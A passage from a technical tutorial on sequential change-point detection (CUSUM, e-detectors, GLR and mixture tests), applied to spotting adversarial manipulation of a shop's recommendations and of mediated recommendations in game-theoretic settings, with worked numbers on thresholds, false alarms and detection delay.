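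1. Without an attack, the likelihood ratio at the end of a cycle averages exactly 1, like a fair bet. It is e^h if the cycle ends at h, which happens with some probability α, and e^−ε otherwise. So αe^h + (1 − α)e^−ε = 1, which makes α approximately ε / (e^h − 1).
2. The sum at the end of a cycle averages about αh − ε. By a result known as Wald's identity, this equals the average length of the cycle times the average change per recommendation, −D0. The average length is therefore (ε − αh) / D0.
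3. Dividing the length by α removes ε and leaves (e^h − 1 − h) / D0.

The same steps with q1 in place of q0 give the formula for the delay.

The restarts account for part of the gap between 980 and 600. The first-order calculation assumes that the sum has to climb all the way to h from its lowest point. Under attack, an ordinary tally dips to about −1 on average before it rises for good, but the restarts erase that dip, which saves 1 nat, or about 70 recommendations.

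The other 310 come from the lower threshold of 9.5 instead of 13.8. The argument for ln γ treated every cycle as one recommendation long and gave it the highest possible chance of a false alarm. In the example, a cycle lasts about five recommendations on average, and its chance of ending at h is only about a twentieth of e^−h. False alarms are therefore about 100 times rarer than the argument guarantees, and the operator can afford a lower threshold. (The formula for γ puts this factor at 1/D0, or 78, because it assumes that the sum lands exactly on the thresholds.)

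| γ | ln γ / D1 | Threshold h | Delay from the more accurate formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 654 | 4.9 | 278 |
| 1 million | 981 | 9.5 | 601 |
| 100 million | 1,308 | 14.1 | 928 |

The difference is about 380 recommendations in every row, so it becomes proportionally smaller as γ grows. This is consistent with Lorden's law, which concerns only the ratio in the limit. But in this example, γ would have to exceed 10²³ before the difference fell below a tenth of Lorden's figure.

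The more accurate formulas also have an error, known as overshoot, because the sum jumps by 0.405 at a time and usually ends up slightly above h instead of exactly on it. Allowing for this raises the delay at a threshold of 9.5 to about 615 recommendations and the mean time to false alarm to about 1.2 million. Ramtin and colleagues proved that the formulas become exact if the attack gets weaker as γ grows and the overshoot shrinks to zero, but they remain approximations for a fixed attack like this one.

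Six hundred is also only an average, with a standard deviation of roughly 270, so some attacks will last more than 1,000 recommendations before the alarm sounds. The next section explains how γ translates into the false alarms an operator sees.

### What the optimality theorem assumes

*Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) describes the theory as settled when both distributions are known. Even then, Moustakides' theorem assumes independent observations and a single lasting change, and it doesn't show that recommender logs meet these conditions. *Autonomous Hamiltonian certification and changepoint detection* calls requiring independence and exactly known distributions "rather strict".

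Dependence between observations can make false alarms much more frequent. Suppose each customer loads the front page five times and sees the same category every time. The shares of the four categories are unchanged, but each choice by the recommender now counts five times. With a threshold of 9.5, the mean time to false alarm drops from about a million recommendations to about 2,000. In this case, the operator can fix the problem by counting each customer once.

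When each action depends on what came before, the operator can replace q0 and q1 with the action's probabilities given that history. Tze Leung Lai proved in 1998 that CUSUM still achieves the ln γ / D1 law in this case, provided that the average log-likelihood ratio after the change converges to a positive constant, which replaces D1. His proof also requires conditions that limit how far this average can stray. The result holds only for large γ, and Moustakides' proof of exact optimality doesn't extend to this case.

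The computation can also be harder when a recommender learns from clicks, because its probabilities during an attack may depend on how long the attack has lasted. Each possible starting point then needs its own running sum. Lai limited the computation by considering only starting points within a recent window. Tartakovsky and colleagues report that this version also achieves the shortest possible delay to first order, under a slightly different limit on false alarms.

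CUSUM also needs the right q1. If the adversary promotes toys instead of garden tools, again at the expense of kitchenware, the sum in the example keeps drifting down and the attack will probably go unnoticed for a very long time. Tests for attacks of unknown form come later.

The change must also be permanent. If the adversary stops after 300 recommendations, the sum will usually be well below 9.5, and it will then drift back towards zero. The theorem does not cover an adversary who repeats this pattern, because q1 no longer describes every recommendation after the change point.

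CUSUM is the best rule only by Lorden's criterion. No rule has the smallest average delay for every possible change point, so any claim of optimality depends on how one combines the delays. For Pollak's criterion, Tartakovsky and colleagues point to the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting points, whereas CUSUM uses only the largest. As γ grows, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure's worst-case delay by Pollak's measure stays within a fixed number of observations of the best possible.

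## Choosing a false-alarm guarantee and setting the threshold

Repeating an ordinary significance test every day is a common mistake because it causes frequent false alarms. In such a test, the operator compares the day's recommendations with the baseline and raises the alarm if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5% of the time. The 5% applies to each day separately, so without an attack the operator still gets a false alarm about every 20 days, and the chance of at least one in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%.

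One false alarm every 20 days may be tolerable, but an operator who reads "5%" as the risk for the whole month will get far more false alarms than expected. The daily test is also slow, because it can't raise an alarm before evening, whereas CUSUM would detect the attack in the four-category example in about nine minutes. Running the daily test on all the data since launch solves neither problem, because a false alarm is still certain eventually and months of normal data dilute the evidence of a new attack.

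### A mean time or a probability

The operator can ask for a mean time to false alarm, γ, of at least some value. Alternatively, it can fix a horizon of m recommendations and ask that the probability of any false alarm within it stay below, say, 5%. For CUSUM with a constant threshold, the two are related by

P(false alarm within m recommendations) ≈ 1 − exp(−m/γ)

The table applies this to the shop's 100,000 recommendations a day. The last column gives the average delay in the four-category example.

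| Horizon | Chance of a false alarm if γ is 1 million | γ needed for a 5% chance | Delay at that γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 9.5% | 1.9 million | 650 |
| 1 week | 50% | 14 million | 790 |
| 30 days | 95% | 58 million | 890 |
| 1 year | almost 100% | 710 million | 1,070 |

Setting γ to one million makes a false alarm within the month almost certain. Reducing that risk to 5% adds only 290 recommendations, or about four minutes, to the detection delay.

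The approximation works because each cycle between CUSUM's restarts has the same tiny chance of ending in a false alarm, so the chance of a false alarm in the near future hardly depends on how long CUSUM has already run without one. This requires a constant threshold, a stable baseline and a γ much longer than a typical cycle. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) cites a 2009 proof by Pollak and Tartakovsky that waiting times become exponential in this way for a broad class of tests. If most false alarms come in the Christmas season, the formula will overstate the risk in June and understate it in December.

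For other stopping rules, γ may give very little information about early false alarms. Ramdas gives the example of a rule that raises a false alarm at step 1 with probability one half and otherwise at step 7, so its mean time to false alarm is 4. A rule for the shop could have a γ of about a million and still raise a false alarm immediately half the time, if it otherwise waited for two million recommendations.

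Some operators might want a milder version of this, because an attack may already be under way when monitoring begins. Ramdas works out an example with normally distributed observations and a γ of 100. The rule uses a low threshold for the first observation, with a 10% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter one afterwards. If the average has already risen by one standard deviation, the rule detects the change on the first observation 39% of the time. A rule that limits the chance of a false alarm at the first step to 1/γ detects it then at most 9% of the time. However, the rule with the low first threshold has a worst-case delay of 11.5 observations by Lorden's criterion, compared with 10.8 for a rule with a constant threshold.

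*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore keeps the requirement on γ and also limits the chance of a false alarm by fixed times. Neither condition implies the other. For example, a rule that raises an alarm at a step chosen uniformly at random from 1 to γ has only a t/γ chance of doing so by step t, but its mean time to false alarm is about γ/2.

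The choice should depend on what happens after an alarm. If an engineer spends an hour checking the logs and then restarts the test, the relevant measure is γ, which describes how often false alarms occur. If the operator would switch off the recommender or accuse a seller of fraud, even one false alarm does lasting damage, so a limit on the probability of any false alarm over the whole period is more suitable. This limit also suits a fixed-length audit, such as one covering an election campaign.

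### Monitoring with no fixed end

An operator may want to limit the probability of any false alarm without knowing how long monitoring will last. No constant threshold for CUSUM can do this, because a test with a finite γ will eventually raise a false alarm. Huang and Veeravalli (2025), in *Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability*, solve this with a threshold that rises over time, an idea they introduced in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon* (2024). At step n the threshold is

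h(n) = ln(ζ(r) nʳ / δ)

Here δ is the permitted probability of a false alarm, r is any number above 1, and ζ(r) is the sum 1 + 1/2ʳ + 1/3ʳ + …. In the proof, a run of evidence might start at any step j. Without an attack, the chance that the tally from step j ever crosses the rising threshold is at most δ / (ζ(r) jʳ). These bounds add up to δ over all j, so the total probability of a false alarm is at most δ.

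With δ at 5% and r at 1.1, the shop's threshold is 18.0 after one day, 21.8 after 30 days and 24.5 after a year. The average detection delay for an attack that begins at those times is about 1,210, 1,470 and 1,670 recommendations, respectively. An operator who knows in advance that monitoring will end after 30 days can use a constant threshold of 13.5, which reduces the average delay to about 890 recommendations.

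Huang and Veeravalli measure speed by latency instead of average delay. Latency is the smallest number of observations that the delay has at most a chosen probability of exceeding, wherever in the horizon the change falls. They proved that the latency of any test grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon, and that their rising threshold achieves this rate. Both results assume independent observations, and the result for CUSUM also requires known distributions.

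Huang and Veeravalli also simulated normally distributed numbers whose average rises from 0 to 1, over horizons of 5,000 to 100,000 steps. The latencies grew in line with the logarithm of the horizon but were well above the theoretical minimum. They think this is probably because the minimum also applies to tests that know the horizon. Another likely reason is that the minimum divides by the logarithm of the average likelihood ratio under the attack, which in this simulation is twice D1. Neither the theorems nor the simulations use recommender data.

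### How an e-detector works

The calculations so far rely on approximations for CUSUM. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) gives test statistics that guarantee a mean time to false alarm without approximations, even if the observations depend on one another. They are easiest to understand through betting.

In step 1, the operator bets a dollar that an attack is under way. Each recommended garden tool multiplies the money by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, each kitchen product multiplies it by 0.35/0.40 = 0.875, and books and toys leave it unchanged. Without an attack, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.875 + 0.5 = 1, so the bet is fair. A fair bet like this is an e-process, meaning a statistic that is never negative and, without an attack, has an average value of at most 1 under any stopping rule.

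**Step 2.** The attack could begin at any time, so the operator bets a new dollar before each recommendation and leaves all earlier bets running.

**Step 3: Combine the bets.** The operator can add up the money from all the bets or take the largest single amount. The sum gives the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure and the maximum gives CUSUM, both before taking logarithms. The operator doesn't need to store each bet separately, because it can update the sum by adding the new dollar to the previous total and multiplying the result by 1.5, 0.875 or 1.

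| Step | Recommendation | Bet from step 1 | Bet from step 2 | Bet from step 3 | Bet from step 4 | Sum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kitchenware | 0.88 | | | | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Garden tool | 1.31 | 1.50 | | | 2.81 | 1.50 |
| 3 | Book | 1.31 | 1.50 | 1.00 | | 3.81 | 1.50 |
| 4 | Kitchenware | 1.15 | 1.31 | 1.00 × 0.875 = 0.88 | 0.88 | 4.21 | 1.31 |

**Step 4 is to raise the alarm when the sum reaches 1/α dollars.** Shin and colleagues write the target mean time to false alarm as 1/α, so α is the permitted rate of false alarms per observation.

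After N steps the operator has staked N dollars. Without an attack the bets are fair, so the average sum at the alarm can't exceed the average number of dollars staked by then, which is the mean time to false alarm. The sum at the alarm is always at least 1/α, so the mean time to false alarm must also be at least 1/α. The maximum never exceeds the sum, so the same threshold gives the same guarantee for the maximum.

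An e-detector is any non-negative statistic whose average value when monitoring stops, if there has been no attack, is at most the average number of steps taken. This must hold for every stopping rule. The average of several e-detectors is also an e-detector, which helps when the operator has several attacks or many groups of users to consider.

### What the guarantee requires and costs

The bets must be fair or unfavourable at every step, given everything that has happened so far, and the operator must fix each multiplier before seeing the recommendation. Under these conditions, Shin and colleagues' false-alarm guarantee doesn't require observations to be independent or identically distributed, and it doesn't depend on when or how an adversary attacks. Their bounds on delay apply more narrowly and typically assume that observations after the change are independent of those before it.

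The operator can keep the guarantee while knowing only part of the baseline. Suppose it is sure only that the chance of a garden tool, given the past, never exceeds 10%. It can use a bet that multiplies its money by 1.5 for each garden tool and by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944 for anything else. This bet is fair at exactly 10% and loses money on average at any lower share, so the guarantee holds even if the share varies from hour to hour. Ignoring the fall in kitchenware reduces the evidence from 0.0141 to 0.0122 nats per recommendation.

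The added delay depends on how the operator combines the bets. Taking the maximum amounts to running CUSUM with the cautious threshold of ln γ, which for a γ of one million raises the average delay from 600 recommendations to about 910. The sum reaches one million sooner because many bets from around the start of the attack win together. By a similar approximation, its delay is about 640, so the guarantee adds only about 40 recommendations. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the operator can't calibrate a lower threshold for the maximum.

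They tested the method on the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, from 2010 to 2018. The baseline assumed only that the team lost by at least one point per game on average and that no margin exceeded 80 points. They set 1/α to 1,000 games, or about 12 seasons, and the alarm sounded during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. This shows that the method works without a model of the scores, but the test covers only one series, with a well-known change.

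The same paper simulates a coin whose chance of heads rises from 50% to 60%, with a target of 500 tosses for γ. CUSUM, given the exact new chance and a tuned threshold, had a worst average delay of 91 tosses. A generalized likelihood ratio test, which estimates the new chance from the data, had a worst average delay of 124. The summed e-detector was given only a range of 51% to 99% for the new chance and used the untuned threshold of 500. Its delay was often shorter than CUSUM's when the change came late, and it had the fewest early false alarms in most cases.

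E-detectors also limit the chance of an early false alarm, which a guarantee on the mean time to a false alarm does not. Ramdas proved that the chance of a false alarm within m steps is at most m/γ when the threshold is γ. If γ is one million, the limit for the first day is 10%, close to the 9.5% from the exponential formula. For a 5% limit over 30 days, or 3 million recommendations, the operator can set the threshold to 3 million / 0.05 = 60 million. The summed version then has a delay of about 930 recommendations, compared with 890 for CUSUM with the approximate threshold.

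The limit still holds if the operator uses the data to decide when to stop monitoring, with the average monitoring time in place of m. Ramdas also proved that, conversely, any alarm rule that satisfies this stronger limit is equivalent to raising an alarm when some e-detector crosses a threshold.

The operator can even limit the probability of a false alarm over all time. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, do this by shrinking the stakes so that they total at most one dollar. The chance that fair bets ever turn one dollar into 20 is at most 5%, so raising the alarm at 20 dollars limits the chance of ever having a false alarm to 5%. But if an attack begins after millions of recommendations, the recent stakes are tiny, so the detection delay grows with the logarithm of the starting time, much as it does with Huang and Veeravalli's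 rising threshold.

### Many segments at once

Suppose a platform runs a separate test for each of 2,000 user segments, and each segment receives 100,000 recommendations a day. If every test has a γ of one million steps, each segment gives a false alarm about once every ten days. If the segments are independent, the platform gets a false alarm about every 1,000,000 / 2,000 = 500 steps, or seven minutes.

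To bring the platform back to one false alarm every ten days, each segment needs a γ of two billion. This raises each threshold by ln 2,000, or about 7.6, from 9.5 to 17.1. In the four-category example, the delay increases by 7.6 / 0.0141, or about 540 recommendations, to 1,140. Running 2,000 times as many tests therefore less than doubles the delay.

The correction depends on how fast each segment produces data. If the shop splits its 100,000 daily recommendations into 2,000 equal segments, each gets 50 a day, and 500 steps take ten days. The shop can then keep a γ of one million per segment and have one false alarm every ten days. However, collecting 600 recommendations from an attacked segment takes 12 days.

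Researchers who run many tests at once usually control the family-wise error rate, which is the probability of any false finding, or the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of findings that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, proved that neither rate can be controlled here if the mean time to false alarm is finite. In the worst case both rates equal one, because even if no attack ever happens, some test will eventually raise an alarm, and every finding at that point is false.

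They propose to measure errors relative to the expected monitoring time instead, which they call error over patience. Their procedures combine e-detectors with two standard corrections:

- **e-Bonferroni** multiplies every segment's threshold by 2,000, which gives the extra 7.6 above.
- **e-Benjamini–Hochberg** multiplies it by only 2,000/k when k segments reach the lower threshold together. If an adversary attacks 100 segments equally, the extra is ln 20, or about 3.0, which saves some 330 recommendations compared with e-Bonferroni.

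The guarantees allow segments to depend on one another, provided that each e-detector remains valid given the data from all segments. A test on one segment could fail this condition if garden tools became more common there shortly after they did in another segment, because its bets would be fair given its own segment's data but not given the data from both. Even when the guarantees hold, dependence can make false alarms cluster.

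### Dependence between recommendations

Successive recommendations to the same customer are often similar, which makes CUSUM's false alarms more frequent, as in the earlier example where each customer saw the same category five times. An e-detector that treats the five recommendations as separate fair bets would also raise false alarms more often. After the first garden tool, the next four recommendations are certain to be garden tools too, so a multiplier of 1.5 for each of them is no longer fair.

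If the operator can estimate the probability of each recommendation given the customer's earlier ones, it can use them in the bets. Saha and Ramdas construct such detectors for sequences in which each observation takes one of two values and depends only on the one before.

When the dependence is too complicated to model, the operator can average the multipliers within a visit and bet once per visit. Five garden tools then multiply the money by 1.5 instead of 1.5⁵ (about 7.6). Without an attack, the expected multiplier is still 1, however strongly the recommendations within a visit depend on one another, as long as each one individually follows the baseline given all the earlier visits.

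If the recommendations were independent after all, this protection makes detection take more than twice as long. Averaging five multipliers yields about 0.027 nats per visit under the attack, whereas multiplying them would yield 0.070.

### Calibrating on clean logs

An operator with a long log from a period without attacks can measure false alarms directly. It runs the test on the log in the original order, restarts the test after each alarm, and divides the number of recommendations by the number of alarms. It then adjusts the threshold until the result matches the target for γ. Unlike a simulation from q0, this replay keeps the dependence between recommendations.

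Real logs are often too short to check the γ the operator wants. Ninety days of the shop's log contain nine million recommendations, so a test with a γ of one million should give about nine false alarms. Even if nine occur, the true γ could plausibly lie between 0.5 and 2.2 million. Estimating it to within about 10% takes around 100 false alarms, or nearly three years of data. If the replay gives no alarms, the operator can be 95% confident only that γ is at least a third of the log's length, or three million recommendations here.

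The operator can estimate γ at high thresholds by replaying the log at low ones, where false alarms are common, and extrapolating. If recommendations are independent and the baseline is correct, adding 1 to the CUSUM threshold multiplies γ by about 2.7. In the example with five identical recommendations per customer, it multiplies γ by only about 1.2. A slow rise is therefore a sign of dependence or an inaccurate baseline, and a threshold from the independent formula would be much too low.

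Another option is to build a longer log by drawing whole days at random from the original. This keeps the dependence within each day, whereas shuffling individual recommendations would destroy it and make the test look safer than it is. But resampling doesn't add new information, so a log built from January to March data still won't include the Christmas season.

The operator should also estimate the baseline from one part of the log and calibrate the threshold on another. If the same data is used for both, the baseline will fit that data's chance fluctuations, and the operator will underestimate the false-alarm rate.

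Finally, replay assumes that the log contains no manipulation. If an adversary was already promoting garden tools during those 90 days, the operator will count the resulting alarms as false and raise the threshold until the attack no longer triggers an alarm. An e-detector's threshold doesn't depend on the log, but its bets do if the operator used the log to estimate the baseline. The operator should therefore investigate the alarms from a replay before raising the threshold to remove them.

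## When the form of the attack is unknown

The CUSUM test in the four-category example requires knowing that the adversary is promoting garden tools in place of kitchenware. An operator who knows only the baseline has to look for many possible attacks at once. The two standard methods are to test against whichever attack fits the data best, or to average the evidence over all the attacks the operator considers possible.

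### Taking the best-fitting attack

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test checks every possible starting time for the attack. For each one, it finds the attacked distribution that makes the recommendations since then most probable and computes its log-likelihood ratio. The test raises an alarm when the largest ratio reaches a threshold.

The problem is easiest when the operator has a short list of suspected attacks. The operator runs one CUSUM for each and raises the alarm as soon as any of them crosses the threshold. *Data-Efficient Minimax Quickest Change Detection with Composite Post-Change Distribution* (2014) describes the GLR test this way. In the shop, an attack can move five percentage points from one category to another in 12 ways. Twelve tests produce more false alarms than one, so the operator must raise the threshold from 9.5 to about 12.0 to keep γ at one million. The higher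 threshold increases the average delay for the attack that moves exposure from kitchenware to garden tools from 600 recommendations to about 780.

If the operator assumes the attack could produce any set of category shares, the best fit is the shares observed since the supposed start of the attack. The log-likelihood ratio is the number of recommendations since that start multiplied by the KL divergence of the observed shares from the baseline. For example, if the last 200 recommendations contain 70 kitchen products, 60 books, 40 toys and 30 garden tools, the log-likelihood ratio is 200 × 0.0141, or 2.8.

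Because the test chooses the attack after seeing the data, the e-detector guarantee from the previous section doesn't apply. After a single garden tool, the best-fitting attack is one that recommends only garden tools, which makes the observation ten times as probable as under the baseline. A single kitchen product is 2.5 times as probable under its own best-fitting attack. Without an attack, this multiplier averages 4, whereas a fair bet's would average 1. The operator therefore has to set the threshold by simulation or approximation.

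### Averaging over possible attacks

A mixture test gives each possible attack a weight in advance and takes the weighted average of their likelihood ratios. In betting terms, the operator splits every new dollar among bets on the attacks before seeing the next recommendation. An average of fair bets is fair, so the summed e-detector's guarantee still holds.

When the money is split among several attacks, only part of it backs the right one. With 12 equally weighted attacks, that part is a twelfth, so the evidence has to make up ln 12, or about 2.5 nats. This adds at most about 180 recommendations to the summed test's delay of 640. Spreading the money evenly over every possible set of category shares leaves about 7.4 nats to make up by the time of the alarm, which raises the delay to roughly 1,170 recommendations. Even a rough idea of what an adversary would want to promote can therefore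 shorten the delay by several hundred recommendations.

The two methods are closely related. Bartroff and Tartakovsky explain that Laplace's method, which approximates the mixture's average from the region around its peak, leads back to the best-fitting attack. Xie and colleagues report that the mixture approach achieves the ln γ / D1 law for practically any choice of weights. But that law describes only the limit as γ grows. At a γ of one million, ln γ is 13.8, so an extra 7.4 nats is a large addition.

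### Computation and memory

CUSUM stores one number, but a GLR or mixture test over a continuous range of attacks generally has to store more, because the best-fitting attack or the average over attacks depends on when the attack is assumed to have started. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (Wang and Xie, 2022), the GLR test generally needs memory and computing time per observation that grow at least in proportion to the length of the log. After a year, the shop would have 36.5 million possible starting points to consider each time it recommended something.

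The usual solution is to consider only recent starting points. According to Wang and Xie, the test remains first-order optimal if the window contains at least ln γ / Dmin observations, where Dmin is the divergence of the weakest attack the operator wants to detect. With γ at one million and Dmin at 0.0141, that is 980 recommendations. In general, the work per observation grows at least with the square of the window length, which here means about a million operations. For category counts, it grows only in proportion to the window length, so each observation requires about a thousand updates, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

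Another method requires less computation. It keeps CUSUM's running sum but replaces the unknown q1 with an estimate. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) computes this estimate from a window of recent observations. *Nearly second-order asymptotic optimality of sequential change-point detection with one-sample updates* (2017) adjusts it slightly after each observation. As long as the estimate uses only earlier recommendations, the likelihood ratio for the next one still has an expected value of 1 when there is no attack.

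Wang and Xie report that the window for such an estimate needs to grow only with the square root of ln γ, but this doesn't give a usable size. In the shop, errors in an estimate from w recommendations reduce each update to the sum by about 1.5/w nats. With a window of 100, the reduction is 0.015 nats, which is more than the 0.0141 that the attack adds, so the sum would tend to fall even during an attack. A window of 500 leaves a net gain of about 0.011 nats per update.

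### A game between an adversary and a victim

The operator can work out which attack a well-informed adversary would choose, instead of allowing for every attack. Kazari and colleagues do this for a mediator whose recommendations form a correlated equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by ignoring her recommendation if the others follow theirs. The adversary tampers with the recommendations to hurt one player, the victim.

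The first experiment uses an extended version of the Game of Chicken, in which two players each choose A, B or C. If both choose A, both get nothing. If one chooses A and the other C, the first gets 9 and the second gets 3. When the mediator recommends C to the victim, it has recommended A to her opponent with probability 4/7 and C with probability 3/7. She does best to follow the advice, which earns her 4.7 on average, compared with 3.9 for switching to A and 2.3 for switching to B.

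The mediator uses only six combinations, and each gives the victim a different payoff. She can therefore infer from her payoff what the mediator recommended to both players, although she sees only her own recommendation. In a game where several combinations give the victim the same payoff, Kazari and colleagues treat them as one. The adversary has no reason to shift probability among them, since this would neither hurt the victim nor affect what she sees.

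The adversary chooses when to start the attack, possibly based on the victim's past payoffs, and which distribution to use from then on. The victim knows π, the distribution when there is no attack. She chooses a stopping rule based on her payoffs and follows the recommendations until the alarm. She loses a fixed amount if the alarm is false. During an attack, she loses the difference between her normal average payoff and what she receives.

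Without further restrictions, the adversary could keep reducing the loss per step while increasing the total loss before detection. Kazari and colleagues therefore require an average loss of at least ε per step. A separate section covers attacks below this minimum.

### The attack that is hardest to detect

The main result about the adversary is that, for a given KL divergence from the baseline, the most harmful attack is

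τθ(u) = π(u) e^(−θu) / Σ π(m) e^(−θm)

where u is the victim's payoff and the sum runs over all possible payoffs m. This distribution is called the exponentially tilted baseline. The tilt θ sets the strength of the attack. At zero the attack leaves the baseline unchanged, and as θ grows the victim gets her worst payoff more and more often.

In the Game of Chicken, the normal average payoff is 6.08. An adversary who wants to lower it by ε = 0.5 needs a tilt of 0.0706:

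| Moves (victim, opponent) | Victim's payoff | Baseline | Tilted attack | Added to the CUSUM sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 9 | 33.3% | 26.7% | −0.224 |
| C, C | 7 | 25.0% | 23.0% | −0.082 |
| A, B | 6 | 2.8% | 2.7% | −0.012 |
| B, B | 5 | 2.8% | 2.9% | +0.059 |
| C, A | 3 | 33.3% | 40.7% | +0.200 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.8% | 3.9% | +0.341 |

The tilted attack changes every probability a little. A cruder adversary could cause the same loss by replacing some of the 9s with 3s and leaving the rest alone, which would give a D1 of 0.0211 nats per play instead of 0.0177.

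Kazari and colleagues prove the result with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter argument. The last column of the table falls by the same amount, 0.0706, for each extra unit of payoff. Its average under an attack therefore depends only on the average payoff. Any attack τ with the same average payoff as τθ then satisfies

D(τ from π) = D(τθ from π) + D(τ from τθ)

The last term is never negative, so no attack that causes the same average loss can have a smaller divergence than the tilted one.

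The same reasoning applies to the shop if the adversary cares only about the share of garden tools. To raise it from 10% to 15%, the adversary should shrink all the other categories by the same proportion. This gives a D1 of 0.0122 nats, compared with 0.0141 when all the exposure comes from kitchenware. (This is a calculation, not a result from recommender data.)

The adversary also has to choose how strong a tilt to use. For small tilts, the loss per step grows in proportion to θ but the divergence grows with its square, so a stronger attack ends much sooner. The table shows this for the three tilts in the experiment, using the first-order delay ln γ / D1 with γ at 50,000:

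| Tilt θ | Loss per play | D1 | First-order delay | Total loss before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0706 | 0.50 | 0.0177 | 610 | 305 |
| 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.0288 | 376 | 240 |
| 0.10 | 0.71 | 0.0355 | 305 | 216 |

The adversary does best with the weakest attack the rules allow. Kazari and colleagues prove that this holds in general as the penalty for a false alarm goes to infinity. In that limit, an adversary that doesn't know the victim's stopping rule can guarantee the largest total loss by using the tilt that causes a loss of exactly ε per step.

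The first row is easy to check by hand. The victim's normal payoffs have a variance of 6.97. For a small attack, the tilt θ is about ε divided by the variance, or 0.072, and the exact value is 0.0706. The divergence is about θε/2, or 0.0177. Since ln 50,000 is 10.8, the first-order delay is 10.8 / 0.0177, or about 610 plays.

### The detection algorithm

The victim's detector is a GLR test whose permitted family contains only tilted attacks that cost at least ε per play. It works as follows:

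1. Choose ε and the target γ, find the smallest permitted tilt θmin, and set a threshold μ.
2. Compute M, which is μ divided by the divergence for θmin. For every window of k plays up to M, find the tilt θ(k) whose divergence is μ/k.
3. For each window, compute the limit z(k) = −(μ + k b(θ(k))) / θ(k), where b(θ) is the logarithm of the sum in the formula for τθ.
4. After each play, update an ordinary CUSUM for the attack with tilt θmin. If the sum exceeds μ, raise the alarm.
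5. If the sum is positive, add up the payoffs from the last k plays for every k, going back no further than the last restart. If any total is below z(k), raise the alarm.
6. If the sum has fallen to zero, erase the payoff totals and start again.

Step 4 detects the weakest permitted attack, and step 5 detects harsher ones faster. If the adversary always gives the victim a payoff of 1, CUSUM gains only 0.341 per play and needs 29 plays to pass a threshold of 9.6, while the three-play window raises the alarm after three plays. For the shortest windows, the tilt in step 2 may not exist, because even the lowest possible payoffs would not provide enough evidence.

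Step 6 keeps the computation small. If a run of payoffs doesn't favour the weakest permitted attack over the baseline, it can't favour a stronger tilted attack either, so the victim can discard that run. Without an attack, the CUSUM returns to zero often, so the victim usually has far fewer than M totals to update.

### Results in two simulated games

For the Game of Chicken, Kazari and colleagues simulated 1,000 episodes of up to 100,000 plays for each attack. The attacks were the three tilts in the table and a distribution drawn at random from those that make the victim lose at least ε. At a γ of 50,000, the weakest tilt took around 500 plays to detect, and the victim lost less than 250 in total. The stronger tilts were detected sooner and did less total damage, as the theory predicts. The detection delay grew with the logarithm of γ.

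The 500-play delay is shorter than the 610 plays given by the first-order formula. The more accurate CUSUM formulas from the earlier section give about 330 plays for a victim who knows the exact attack, so allowing for the whole tilted family seems to increase the delay by about half.

The cap of 100,000 plays makes the measured γ slightly uncertain. If the researchers counted each capped episode as 100,000 plays in the average, a measured γ of 50,000 corresponds to a true value of about 63,000. This difference changes the delay by only about 13 plays.

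Kazari and colleagues illustrate the choice of ε with a game of 500 plays, in which the victim can tolerate a loss of 250, or about 8% of her expected total. An attack that causes a loss of 0.5 per play stays within that limit even if nobody detects it, so in such a short game the detector is useful mainly against stronger attacks.

The second, much larger experiment uses the Sioux Falls traffic model, in which 528 players each send goods between two points on a network of 24 nodes and 76 edges. Each player has five possible routes, which gives 5⁵²⁸ combinations, too many to compute a correlated equilibrium directly. The researchers instead used a learning algorithm to find an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Under this weaker condition, a player has no reason to ignore the mediator before hearing the recommendation, but might have one afterwards.

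The victim's payoffs, which are based on travel times, were sorted into 1,000 bins, and ε was set at 0.1, compared with a normal average payoff of 4.77. The three tilts were 0.18, 0.48 and 0.88, and each episode lasted up to 10,000 steps. The detector again limited the damage, but the range of γ was too narrow to show that the delay grows logarithmically.

The approximation θε/2 gives a divergence of about 0.009 nats for the weakest attack. With a γ of 5,000, this makes the first-order delay about 950 steps, or more than two and a half years if each step is a driver's daily trip.

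Both experiments used constant attacks and gave the detector the same baseline that generated the normal recommendations. They therefore don't test attacks that vary over time, or what happens when the victim's estimate of the baseline is wrong. Kazari and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could test both.

### Problems with the threshold

The published formula for the threshold is

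μ = ln(3(D + 1)²) + ln γ − ln ln γ

where D is the divergence of the weakest permitted attack. (The paper writes it in terms of α = 1/γ.) For a γ of 50,000, it gives 9.57, which is less than ln γ = 10.8. This is suspicious. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* (2018) shows that a threshold of ln γ limits the chance of a false alarm to 1/γ for a one-sided test against a single known attack. A GLR test takes the largest value over many attacks, so it should need a higher threshold, not a lower one.

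In a simple example, the mean time to false alarm falls short of the theoretical guarantee of at least 50,000 plays. Each payoff of 1 has a baseline probability of 1/36, so three in a row can contribute up to 3 × ln 36, or 10.75 nats. That exceeds the threshold of 9.57, so the three-play window raises the alarm. Without an attack, such a run occurs about every 48,000 plays on average. False alarms from other causes can only shorten the mean time to false alarm, so it must be below 48,000 plays.

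The formula may contain a sign error. If ln ln γ should be added rather than subtracted, the threshold rises to 14.3. The simulations don't depend on the formula, because the researchers measured the false alarms at each threshold. Anyone who uses the detector should measure them too.

Kazari and colleagues also state that the probability of ever raising a false alarm tends to zero. This can be true of a single one-sided test, but not of the detector, whose mean time to false alarm is finite.

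### Attacks outside the tilted family

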